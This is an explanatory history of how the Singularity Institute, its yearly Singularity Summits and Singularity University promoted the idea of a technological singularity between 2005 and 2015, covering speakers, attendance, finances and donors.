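# The Singularity Summits, Singularity University and how the singularity idea was brought to the public

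## What "singularity" meant in 2005 and who promoted it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms civilization. For decades the idea circulated mostly among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and members of a few internet mailing lists. Between about 2006 and 2015, a small group of people, most of them in or near Silicon Valley, brought it to the general public. Two organizations were responsible for much of this publicity. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started a school, Singularity University. The two organizations used the word "singularity" in different senses and wanted different things from their audiences.

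The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. Astrophysicists borrowed it for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to a conversation in the 1950s between the mathematicians Stan Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that ever faster technical progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) treats this remark as the first reference to the event he predicts. But in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had written that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of normal progress, not of the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential to the singularity.

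### Three senses of the word

The oldest of the three senses is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he was in favour of doing so. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. His argument relies on a feedback loop and doesn't require a growth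 curve or a particular date.

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote about a "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and in a novel in 1986, and set the idea out at a NASA symposium in 1993. He adopted Good's idea of a runaway and widened the ways it could begin. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge was most interested in the effect on foresight. Past that point "our models must be discarded", because nobody can work out what a mind greater than their own will do. He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had noticed this first, when they kept reaching a point beyond which they could not extrapolate. He would be surprised if the event came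 before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk seventeen years later, Vinge (2010) kept those dates and said that people still knew no more about what the world would be like afterwards.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a future period in which accelerating technical change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes the acceleration to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each generation of technology helps build the next, so progress is exponential, though most people expect it to be linear. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Unlike Vinge, he thinks it is possible, though hard, to see past the singularity's event horizon, and much of the book describes what he expects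 there.

He also gives a date, 2045, and the route to it is arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research project on AI forecasting, lays out the steps:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy hardware that performs about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world will by then be spending about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new hardware will come to about 10²⁶ computations per second.
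- Kurzweil puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at the same figure, 10²⁶. He does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second by itself. A year's new hardware will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and this is where he places the event.

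He expects human-level AI well before that date. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning it will be indistinguishable from a person in conversation.

"Three Major Singularity Schools", a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, is the standard source for separating the three senses. It names the schools Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gives each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support one another: change speeds up, minds better than ours would make the world stranger than gadgets do, and intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claims conflict. For example, some people describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They contradict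 both Vinge, who thinks such predictions are impossible, and the followers of Good, who expect progress to depart from the earlier trend as soon as fast machine minds take over the research.

Yudkowsky had run into this conflict in person. In the mailing-list post *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) recalls an online discussion with Vinge in which Kurzweil forecast superhuman AI for 2029 but said the singularity would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. The eleven-year wait makes no sense in Good's scheme, in which machine intelligence breaks the existing trend in technology. At another meeting, Yudkowsky asked why machines that think a million times faster than people would not speed technology up. Kurzweil answered that they were one more reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. The reply is less odd than Yudkowsky found it, because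 in Kurzweil's book self-improving machines allow the curve to continue once unaided humans can no longer keep up with it.

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people kept mashing the three ideas into "Singularity paste". He disliked even more a fourth meaning, that the singularity was a religion of nerds who believed something huge was coming. He thought casual readers invented this meaning after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. Journalists also asked Vinge whether the singularity was a "Rapture of the Nerds". Promoters of the word in these years had to deal with that reaction as well as the three theses.

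### The promoters and their first audience

Kurzweil was the best known of them. He had been an inventor since the 1970s and had concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he started charting technology trends. In two earlier books, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had forecast machines that would match and then pass human intelligence. Viking published his *The Singularity Is Near*, which runs to more than 600 pages, in September 2005. His promises in it include lives as long as people want and microscopic robots that clean up industrial pollution. He writes that by the end of the century, the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

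The Singularity Institute was far smaller and came out of the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity". He met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on a mailing list for Extropians, an early transhumanist group. They founded the Institute with Sabine Atkins in Atlanta on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

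At first the aim was to reach the singularity quickly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) describes the technologies and efforts needed to get from the world of 2000 to a smarter-than-human intelligence. The method was a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it can decide for itself what to do next. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that an intelligence greater than ours would also have a greater morality, which left little reason to wait.

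He gave up the assumption gradually. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. In April 2001, in a notice that appears under Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that the Institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI". By June he had finished *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document on how to design a reliably benevolent AI and how its psychology might differ from a human one. Work towards building an AI continued, and in July the Institute began developing its own programming language, Flare, which it dropped only in 2003. For a while, Yudkowsky treated safety as an extra requirement for a machine he still meant to build as soon as he had the money.

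The Institute's tax returns show the same change happening more slowly. US nonprofits state their purpose each year on a public return, Form 990. Timelines records that up to 2006 the Institute's purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to foster a community of researchers. In 2010 the directors added the wider aim of improving humanity's chance of surviving future technological advances.

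Before 2006 the Institute mostly addressed the community it had grown out of. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's yearly conference in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 its people spoke at Stanford, at a life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation. Its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, started in March 2004, and in February 2005 the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where there was money. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000 that winter and joined the board of advisors in February 2006. Diamandis, who became involved a little later, was known for the X Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for technical feats. He brought to Singularity University an interest in what entrepreneurs could do with new technology.

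### What each side wanted from the public

The word "singularitarian" shows the difference. It began in 1991 among the Extropians as a name for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky's circle redefined it to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about and to make it go well. Kurzweil used it for a person who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

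Kurzweil wanted people to stop expecting the future to resemble the recent past. He calls projecting today's pace forward the most important failure in forecasting, and he spends most of his opening chapter arguing against it, with a parable about lily pads that double until they cover a lake and many graphs of accelerating trends. He thought people who recognized this acceleration could welcome what was coming and make use of it, much as he had in timing his own inventions. Singularity University took up the practical side of this idea by teaching people to work with fast-moving technologies.

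The Institute needed fewer people, and a large audience was useful to it mainly for the few who might do its research or fund it. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky wrote in an April 2003 update that the Institute was looking for "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The search was still going on eight years later. According to February 2011 notes in the files of Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organization, staff were trying to publish papers in academic venues to raise the group's prestige, and Yudkowsky planned to attend a conference on general AI in the hope of meeting people for a future Friendly AI team.

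Yudkowsky stated the difference most bluntly in his 2002 post, though it gives only one side's view. He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and his own group "people with a cause". He wrote that for Kurzweil, winning the argument meant convincing an audience that the singularity would happen, so he saw any suggestion that people could change the outcome as a weakness in his case. This is too harsh as a description of the 2005 book. Kurzweil gives a long chapter to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, and he says that the singularity will also amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. But his emphasis is different, as his use of Good's famous passage shows. He prints it at the head of a section and stops at the claim that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make. In the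 version Vinge quotes, the sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it, which is the problem the Institute existed to address.

In the same post, Yudkowsky gave a reason for sharing the name: people who heard the "safe, sanitized" version of the idea that Kurzweil was promoting might search for the word and find the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's model was wrong and would not spread it himself, but he judged its effect to be probably a net benefit. The two sides launched the Summit together in 2006, and Kurzweil's name appeared on the Institute's board. But in a discussion under Joshua Fox's essay *The Singularity Wars*, written after the Institute had changed its name, one commenter cited board minutes which suggested that, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson, Kurzweil had for most of the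 time not known he was a member.

The arrangement caused problems, first for the Institute's side. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer who worked on the Institute's media relations, objected when news of Singularity University came out in 2009. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported his complaint that three competing schools were using the word "singularity" and that it had lost any useful meaning as a result. Fox, a supporter of the Institute, came to think that the two organizations shared almost nothing but the word. He thought this confused outsiders, but he saw no quarrel over it.

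### Timeline, 2005 to 2015

Most of the dates up to 2013 come from Timelines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| September 2005 | Viking publishes Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel matches donations to the Institute up to $100,000 |
| May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit meets at Stanford University |
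| September 2007 | Yudkowsky publishes "Three Major Singularity Schools" |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a website on rationality that becomes a recruiting ground for the Institute |
| 2009 | Kurzweil and Diamandis announce Singularity University |
| November 2011 | Luke Muehlhauser becomes the Institute's executive director |
| October 2012 | The Institute holds its last Summit |
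| December 2012 | Singularity University announces that it has acquired the Summit |
| January 2013 | The Institute renames itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| April 2013 | MIRI says it will do less public outreach and more mathematical research |
| 2014 | The film *Transcendence* and an op-ed by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists bring warnings about AI to a wide public |
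| 2015 | Nate Soares succeeds Muehlhauser at MIRI |

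## How the Singularity Summits were run, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Summit was the Institute's main way of reaching people outside its own circle. It was held seven times, beginning in 2006 as a free day of talks at Stanford University and ending in 2012 as a paid weekend in San Francisco, with an offshoot in Australia. Every year the organizers faced much the same decisions: whether to charge for seats, whether to stay near their base in California or go to New York, how many critics to put on stage, and whether to cover only artificial intelligence or include any striking technology.

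Accounts of who founded the Summit differ. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page on the Institute's website, names the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. Others name Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, in place of the Institute. Both versions leave out the people who did the organizing. Timelines lists the Summit among the achievements of Tyler Emerson, the executive director until early 2009. In *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha (2009) gave the main credit for that event to Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis.

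### Stanford, 2006

In April 2006 the Institute and Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program announced a one-day event for 13 May in the university's Memorial Auditorium. In their press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), they promised free entry and called the singularity a "radical and controversial scenario". An online events listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* by michaelroyames (2006), put the limit at around 1,800 seats and asked people to reserve. Two days before the event there was a waiting list, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006).

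Free entry and a university host suited a small nonprofit that few people had heard of. Curious people had to give up only a Saturday to attend, and the invitation listed Stanford's name before the Institute's.

A good share of the first programme was on the Institute's own subject. Kurzweil gave the keynote, on whether the singularity would have a "hard or soft takeoff", meaning a sudden or a gradual rise from human-level machines to far more capable ones. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Yudkowsky spoke on why an intelligence explosion matters to people.

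Two speakers opposed Kurzweil, for different reasons. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that events would go as Kurzweil predicted. An attendee's blog post, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), describes him as one of the less hostile sceptics. He had become interested in the idea around 1999, when *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared, and had then explained his philosophical reservations in a paper on Moore's law and the fate of humanity. At Stanford he used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people will move human intelligence onto computers. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2006), in *short attention span theater*, enjoyed the cartoons but still speculated about uploads. He expected researchers to upload another primate before a human, because regulators would want animal trials.

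Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, objected to the goal. In his 2003 book *Enough* he had argued that people should refuse to re-engineer themselves, because re-engineering would take away what gives human lives their meaning. His talk at Stanford was titled "Being good enough". If McKibben was right, the future Kurzweil predicted should be avoided even if his graphs were accurate.

Other speakers barely touched on the singularity. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described Stanley, the driverless car that had won his team a desert race in 2005. The writer Cory Doctorow spoke about copyright law as a threat to technical progress. The audience seems to have liked these talks. *Is the singularity near?* named Thrun's as one of the three most valuable of the day, along with Kurzweil's and Hofstadter's.

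### San Francisco and San Jose, 2007 and 2008

The second Summit was held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Ronald Bailey (2007) put attendance at about 600. He reported that attendees considered both the question in his title and whether an AI would turn the whole Earth into "computronium", matter rearranged to do nothing but compute.

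This programme was the closest to the Institute's interests. Yudkowsky spoke twice, once on his three singularity schools and once on the challenge of Friendly AI. Steve Omohundro discussed the nature of self-improving AI, J. Storrs Hall proposed a revision of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke on the history and future of technological change. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had become the Institute's research director that year, called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered some dissent with "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", a title that contradicts the sudden break implied by Good's argument.

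In 2008 the Summit was shortened to one day, 25 October, and held in the small Montgomery Theater in San Jose. The organizers scheduled more speakers, gave each less time, and began charging admission. TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* estimates that about 500 people came. The economist James Miller teased the attendees, saying that a rational believer would not risk dying on the way to the conference and missing utopia.

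The main guest from industry was Justin Rattner, chief technology officer of the chipmaker Intel. *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a post that carries the Institute's announcement, billed him as examining whether the singularity was plausible. At an Intel conference that August he had explained why he expected the gap between humans and machines to close by 2050, about two decades later than Kurzweil's date of 2029. His Summit talk was about Intel and the continuation of Moore's law. This was relevant because Kurzweil's dates depend on computing getting steadily cheaper, and Intel had to make that happen. Rattner could speak with authority about getting more computation per dollar, but not about whether anyone would know how to turn it into intelligence.

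The rest of the 2008 programme covered a wider range of topics than before. Esther Dyson spoke on personal genomics, Marshall Brain on robots and unemployment, and Diamandis on the X Prize, a few months before he and Kurzweil announced Singularity University. Kurzweil debated the science writer John Horgan and the engineering journalist Glenn Zorpette. Yudkowsky gave no talk, and no title that year mentioned AI safety.

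### Between New York and San Francisco, 2009 to 2012

Michael Vassar became the Institute's president in February 2009 and took the Summit to New York that October. From then on it alternated between New York, which had the national press and the financial industry, and the Bay Area, where it was near the Institute's staff and the technology companies. Two London hedge fund managers told Courtney Boyd Myers, reporting for *Forbes*, that they had flown in for the weekend because the singularity was vital to their long-term investments (*Machine Intelligence*, 2009).

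More than 800 people came to the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan, on 3 and 4 October. A weekend ticket cost $498. The programme had some 30 sessions, including panels on venture capital and the scientific method. The Institute's press release (Singularity Institute (2009)) also advertised the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for testing the accuracy of political experts, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on the mathematics of beauty and creativity. David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, spoke on simulation and the singularity.

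Myers found that Brad Templeton's talk on the future of cars was a crowd favourite, partly for its videos of robotic cars. Templeton said robots would not drink and drive, and an insurance agent asked what would then happen to collision insurance. Ed Boyden of MIT pointed out that 100,000 people already had cochlear implants and 30,000 had deep brain stimulators. Thiel connected the singularity with the financial crisis. He argued that lenders give credit because they expect growth, so a severe credit crisis means they were wrong about growth, and he blamed a shortage of new technology. Vassar came closest to the Institute's own message when he said that humans after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish" are today.

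In August 2010 the Summit returned to San Francisco, where several speakers asked how much an AI designer needs to learn from biology. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski argued that reverse-engineering the brain was within reach. Demis Hassabis, also a neuroscientist, proposed combining machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how networks of brain cells work together. He presented this as a new approach to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can. The year before, Randal Koene had urged the audience to support whole brain emulation, or copying a brain into software. Hassabis's plan was more modest because it would borrow the brain's methods without reproducing its wiring.

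Shane Legg, who was trying to raise money with Hassabis to start DeepMind, spoke on universal measures of intelligence. Good's argument depends on such a measure, since a test designed for humans may mean little for a machine. Legg and Marcus Hutter, who spoke in 2009, had already proposed a formal definition. It rates an agent by the reward it can expect to earn across all environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. The score can't be computed exactly, but the definition applies equally well to people, animals and programs.

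The biologist Dennis Bray dissented in a talk called "What cells can do that robots can't". As *Time* magazine reported it, he granted that the parts of a cell act somewhat like the parts of an electronic circuit, but said that cell parts can adopt vastly more states. This is because chemical processes keep modifying proteins, which behave differently depending on where they are and what they are attached to. The combinations give a living cell an almost unlimited capacity to store information about past and present conditions and to prepare for future ones. If single cells do much of the brain's information processing, Kurzweil's figure for the brain's capacity is too low and his dates are too early. Bray's point is much less of a problem for Legg's approach, in which a machine may reach its score by any method.

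The same weekend included a talk by the magician and debunker James Randi on scientific consensus and another about a mouse that regenerates tissue. In Science 2.0's *Singularity Stole My ATM Card*, one science writer advised against taking such an event too seriously or criticizing it too seriously. Speculation was fun, the writer argued, but science was slow, incremental and fastidious, and speculating about the car of the future does not earn a person the credibility of Ford's head of engineering.

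The 2011 Summit, held in New York on 15 and 16 October, included four talks that covered Watson, the IBM question-answering system that had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February. David Ferrucci, who led the project, spoke about Watson and how people perceive AI, and joined his colleague Dan Cerutti for a session on turning the system into a business. Ken Jennings, one of the beaten champions, described competing against it. Kurzweil placed Watson in a progression from Eliza, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, to a future machine that will pass the Turing test. The talks suited a general audience, since most people in the room could have watched the match. Watson was weaker as evidence for the singularity, because it showed that a large team could build a machine to win one game of language and facts, but it could not design better machines.

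The best-placed critic that year was the economist Tyler Cowen. He had just published *The Great Stagnation*, which argued that innovation in rich countries had slowed, a claim that directly contradicts Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Cowen gave a talk on the book and then debated the matter with Vassar.

The last Summit met at the Nob Hill Masonic Center in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. It had the best-known speakers of any Summit and the loosest theme. Temple Grandin spoke on how different people think, Steven Pinker on the history of violence, and Carl Zimmer on viruses. The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman answered questions. Vinge returned with a talk on "first movers". Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, spoke on the promise and peril of the singularity, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke on AI's "barrier of meaning".

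Melbourne hosted spin-off conferences in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Their speakers included Chalmers, Hutter, Goertzel and Omohundro from the American events, and also the physicist Lawrence Krauss and the performance artist Stelarc. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) treated Australia as a market into which the Summit could expand if events there made a profit.

| Year | Date and place | Attendance | Admission |
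|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Memorial Auditorium, Stanford | Fully booked, about 1,800 seats | Free |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | About 600 | Free by most accounts |
| 2008 | 25 October, Montgomery Theater, San Jose | About 500 | First year of fees |
| 2009 | 3–4 October, 92nd Street Y, New York | More than 800 | $498 for the weekend |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | About 1,000 | Paid |
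| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | 800 to 1,000, the usual range | Paid |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | 800 to 1,000, the usual range | Paid |

The attendance figures are rough and come from reporters and the Institute itself. The strategic plan, from the summer after the 2010 event, gives a figure of about 1,000 for the Summit in general. People connected with the Institute also thought 2010 had drawn the largest crowd so far. That is hard to reconcile with a fully booked 1,800-seat hall in 2006, unless many people who had reserved free seats did not attend.

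### What the Summits cost and earned

In 2011 a LessWrong member went through the Institute's tax returns to decide whether to donate for the first time. The resulting post, *SIAI* (2011), is the fullest account of the Summit's finances. The 2007 event's reported expenses, spread over several parts of the return, came to $101,577, or roughly $170 for each of the 600 people who attended. That total was nearly a third of the $323,000 that the Institute's three largest donors gave that year.

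While the Summit was free, it used money that could have paid for research. In 2008 the Institute introduced registration fees and began to accept sponsors. The change may have been more gradual than this suggests, because *SIAI* describes the Summit as free until 2008 but reports the first income from it in 2007. After that, costs rose every year and income rose with them, so the Summit had little effect on the rest of the budget.

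Ticket sales in New York must have brought in a good deal less than $398,400, the total if all 800 people had paid the published price of $498. The people in the hall included speakers, staff, volunteers and journalists, who don't normally buy tickets, and conferences tend to sell some seats at a discount to students and those who book early.

The Institute's other figures also suggest that ticket income in 2009 was well below the full-price total. Full-price tickets for 800 people would have made up 63% of that year's gross receipts of $631,794, but *SIAI* found that Thiel and a few other large donors supplied most of the Institute's revenue. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the tax returns, shows $158,891 of programme income in 2010, when the Summit was the only programme that earned any. About 1,000 people attended that year, so the average was about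 $159 a head. At the same average, the 2009 audience would have paid about $127,000, less than a third of the full-price total. This is only a rough guide, since the Institute may have changed its prices between the two years, and the returns may count some sponsors' money as donations.

The Summit first made a surplus in 2010, according to *SIAI*, whose author was surprised that it made money. The 2010 tax return was not yet available, so the claim probably came from the Institute's staff. In February 2011 they also told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", and that August the Institute's strategic plan described it as "beginning to yield a profit". A slight surplus on receipts of about $159,000 cannot have covered much of the Institute's spending, which was $644,669 in 2010.

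Programme income then grew to $282,134 in 2011, almost 30% of the Institute's revenue, and to $295,086 in 2012. Some of this may have come from the rationality camps the Institute had begun running. In 2013, when the Institute ran neither the camps nor the Summit, programme income was $1,203, according to ProPublica.

These sums leave out much of the staff's time. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer and one of very few full-time employees, spent all of December 2011 preparing for the October 2012 Summit, according to a progress report to supporters (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012). She had come to the Institute as an intern in September 2009. In November, a month after the New York Summit, she uncovered an embezzlement. The Institute reported the loss as $118,803, more than the 2007 Summit had cost. She joined the staff that December and was executive producer of the last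 three Summits.

### The dispute over off-topic speakers

The Institute's supporters made the sharpest complaints about the programme. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox wrote that the Summit "was always off-topic" and had more in common with Singularity University than with the Institute, which owned it. Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and even the Institute's people often talked about rationality or the scientific process instead of the singularity.

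For the later years, the list of talks on MIRI's website supports Fox's claim. Of the 21 sessions listed for 2010, only one has Friendly AI in its title, and the speaker was David Hanson, a designer of lifelike robots. Yudkowsky's subject that year was "Simplified humanism and positive futurism". In 2011 it was one of 24, Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in Friendly AI. But "always" is too strong, because audiences in 2006 and 2007 heard a good deal about superintelligence and its dangers. The program moved away from these subjects when the Summits began charging for admission. The organizers may have felt that people who pay hundreds of dollars for a weekend expect variety and famous names, although they did not give this as their reason.

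Fox thought the Summit's purpose was publicity, and that by appearing on stage its "geek heroes" tacitly endorsed the Institute's seriousness, if not its views. The economist Robin Hanson had made the same point more harshly in *Singularity PR Dupes?* (Hanson, 2009), written before he spoke in New York. He found from the programme that most of the distinguished guests would talk on their usual topics. Only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Institute's Anna Salamon would directly address the controversial claims, all three in favour. Hanson saw himself as the only speaker on the other side, and his talk, on how society identifies experts, would touch on the claims only in passing. It looked to him as if the organizers hoped to gain credibility for their claims from respected people who never discussed them, and even to take credit for holding a "dialog".

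Hanson had specific disagreements that a real debate could have aired. He denied that economic or technical progress was accelerating much. He expected smarter-than-human machines in roughly 50 to 200 years, most likely after emulated human brains had transformed the economy. He thought social scientists could say a lot about the period of emulated brains, so he rejected the idea that nobody can see past the singularity. He considered it extremely unlikely that one machine or a small group would take over everything, because innovation had hardly ever worked that way. He agreed that some people should study how to give machines stable values, but he wanted most futurists to work on likelier scenarios.

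His reading of the programme was a little harsh. Chalmers, Thiel and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey all gave talks with "singularity" in the title, and Bela Nagy compared methods of forecasting technology. But he was right about the shortage of opponents, as the 2009 session on "Critics of the singularity" was given to Kurzweil.

One of the organizers replied in the comments under Hanson's post that association with high-status people was necessary but not sufficient to make an issue mainstream. He wrote that speakers who accepted an invitation implied little or no agreement with the claims, but very strongly implied that the organizers had enough standing to deserve a hearing. He would have liked more thoughtful academic critics but did not believe many existed, unless the Summit's own speakers counted. Another reader was surprised that Hanson, who often wrote about status and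 signalling, did not applaud the Summit. This reader argued that it was raising the status of futurism as a whole, which would help Hanson's own career.

The prestige the Summits borrowed from their speakers worked on some audiences but not others. According to the Singularity Institute's plan, a record of prestigious speakers made it easier to recruit more of them. The plan also named three speakers, Chalmers, Omohundro and Miller, as having gone on to produce important work relevant to the Institute's mission. Chalmers is the best example, because he had not written or spoken publicly about his views on the intelligence explosion before the Summit invited him. Attracting one philosopher of his rank helped the Institute's research more than attracting several hundred people who enjoyed the videos of robotic cars.

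Karnofsky, who advised donors, was harder to impress. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he said he would attend that year because he was drawn to a community that thought critically about how to do as much good as possible, though he did not recommend giving to the Institute. He was still unconvinced after the event. In February 2011 he told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for example as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied with two names, Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel, but said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. Tallinn, who spoke at the next two Summits, was the kind of guest the critics had asked for, because he had looked for a good rebuttal of the Institute's arguments, found none, and become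 a donor.

Some donors thought the Summit was reducing support for the Institute. When the Institute sold the event to Singularity University at the end of 2012, one of them commented under Fox's essay that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the Institute. The donor was now likely to give more than if the Institute had kept the conference.

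## How the promoters found patrons in Silicon Valley

Tickets and sponsorship paid for only a small part of the Singularity Institute's work. Donations made up 83% of its income in 2010 and 70% in 2011, according to ProPublica, and much of that money came from a few rich people. Some of them were also looking for companies to invest in, and could meet founders at the Summit. The 2010 Summit helped two London researchers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, reach Peter Thiel, who became the first large investor in their company, DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind a little over three years later, and had hired Ray Kurzweil in the meantime.

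### The Institute's donors

In 2007 Thiel gave the Institute $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. *SIAI*, the LessWrong analysis of the tax returns, describes that year's donations as "largely composed" of these three gifts. Together they came to $323,000, which was probably also more than half of the Institute's total income, since the Summit was only beginning to bring in money.

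The analyst had expected to find many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts, and admitted to being badly wrong. The Institute did have some small donors. Louie Helm, who coordinated its fundraising, reported in a comment under the analysis that its page on Facebook's Causes service had collected $9,606, about a thirteenth of Thiel's 2007 gift. That total ranked the Institute roughly 350th among the charities on the service.

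The large gifts turned the Institute from a project into an organization with a payroll. Until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. In 2006, when donations first jumped, it began reporting its officers' pay as salaries, and their total pay rose sharply. Officers' pay then fell for several years while donations kept growing, and more of the money went to programmes such as the Summit and a visiting fellows scheme.

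A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason first met Thiel in September 2007, at a party for about 100 people in Thiel's San Francisco house that opened that year's Summit. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, the interview that followed, introduces Thiel as an adviser to the Institute, which he also funded, and a self-described libertarian. His reasons for supporting the Institute differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Yudkowsky had thought much the same in 2000, but by the time of Thiel's first large gifts he had come to see an AI built in haste as the main danger.

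Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, donated because he took that danger seriously. The Institute did not have to choose between the two men's reasons for giving, because its stated aim, to build or at least design a safe self-improving AI, appealed both to a donor who wanted such a machine soon and to one who was concerned about its safety.

With so few donors, the Institute had little protection against a bad year. *SIAI* calculated that the Institute's reserves would not cover twelve months of spending, and recommended building them up. A contractor with access to the accounts made matters worse in 2009 by embezzling $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel gave in 2007 and 19% of the Institute's gross receipts for 2009. The Institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. It told supporters little while the case was open, which annoyed some of them. One commenter called it "totally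 embarrassing" that people who worked to protect humanity from extinction had not protected themselves from such an ordinary risk.

The theft also changed who oversaw the Institute's finances. By 2011 three recent major donors held a majority on the five-member board, alongside Vassar and Yudkowsky. Board members could check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed transactions at monthly meetings, which was sensible after an embezzlement.

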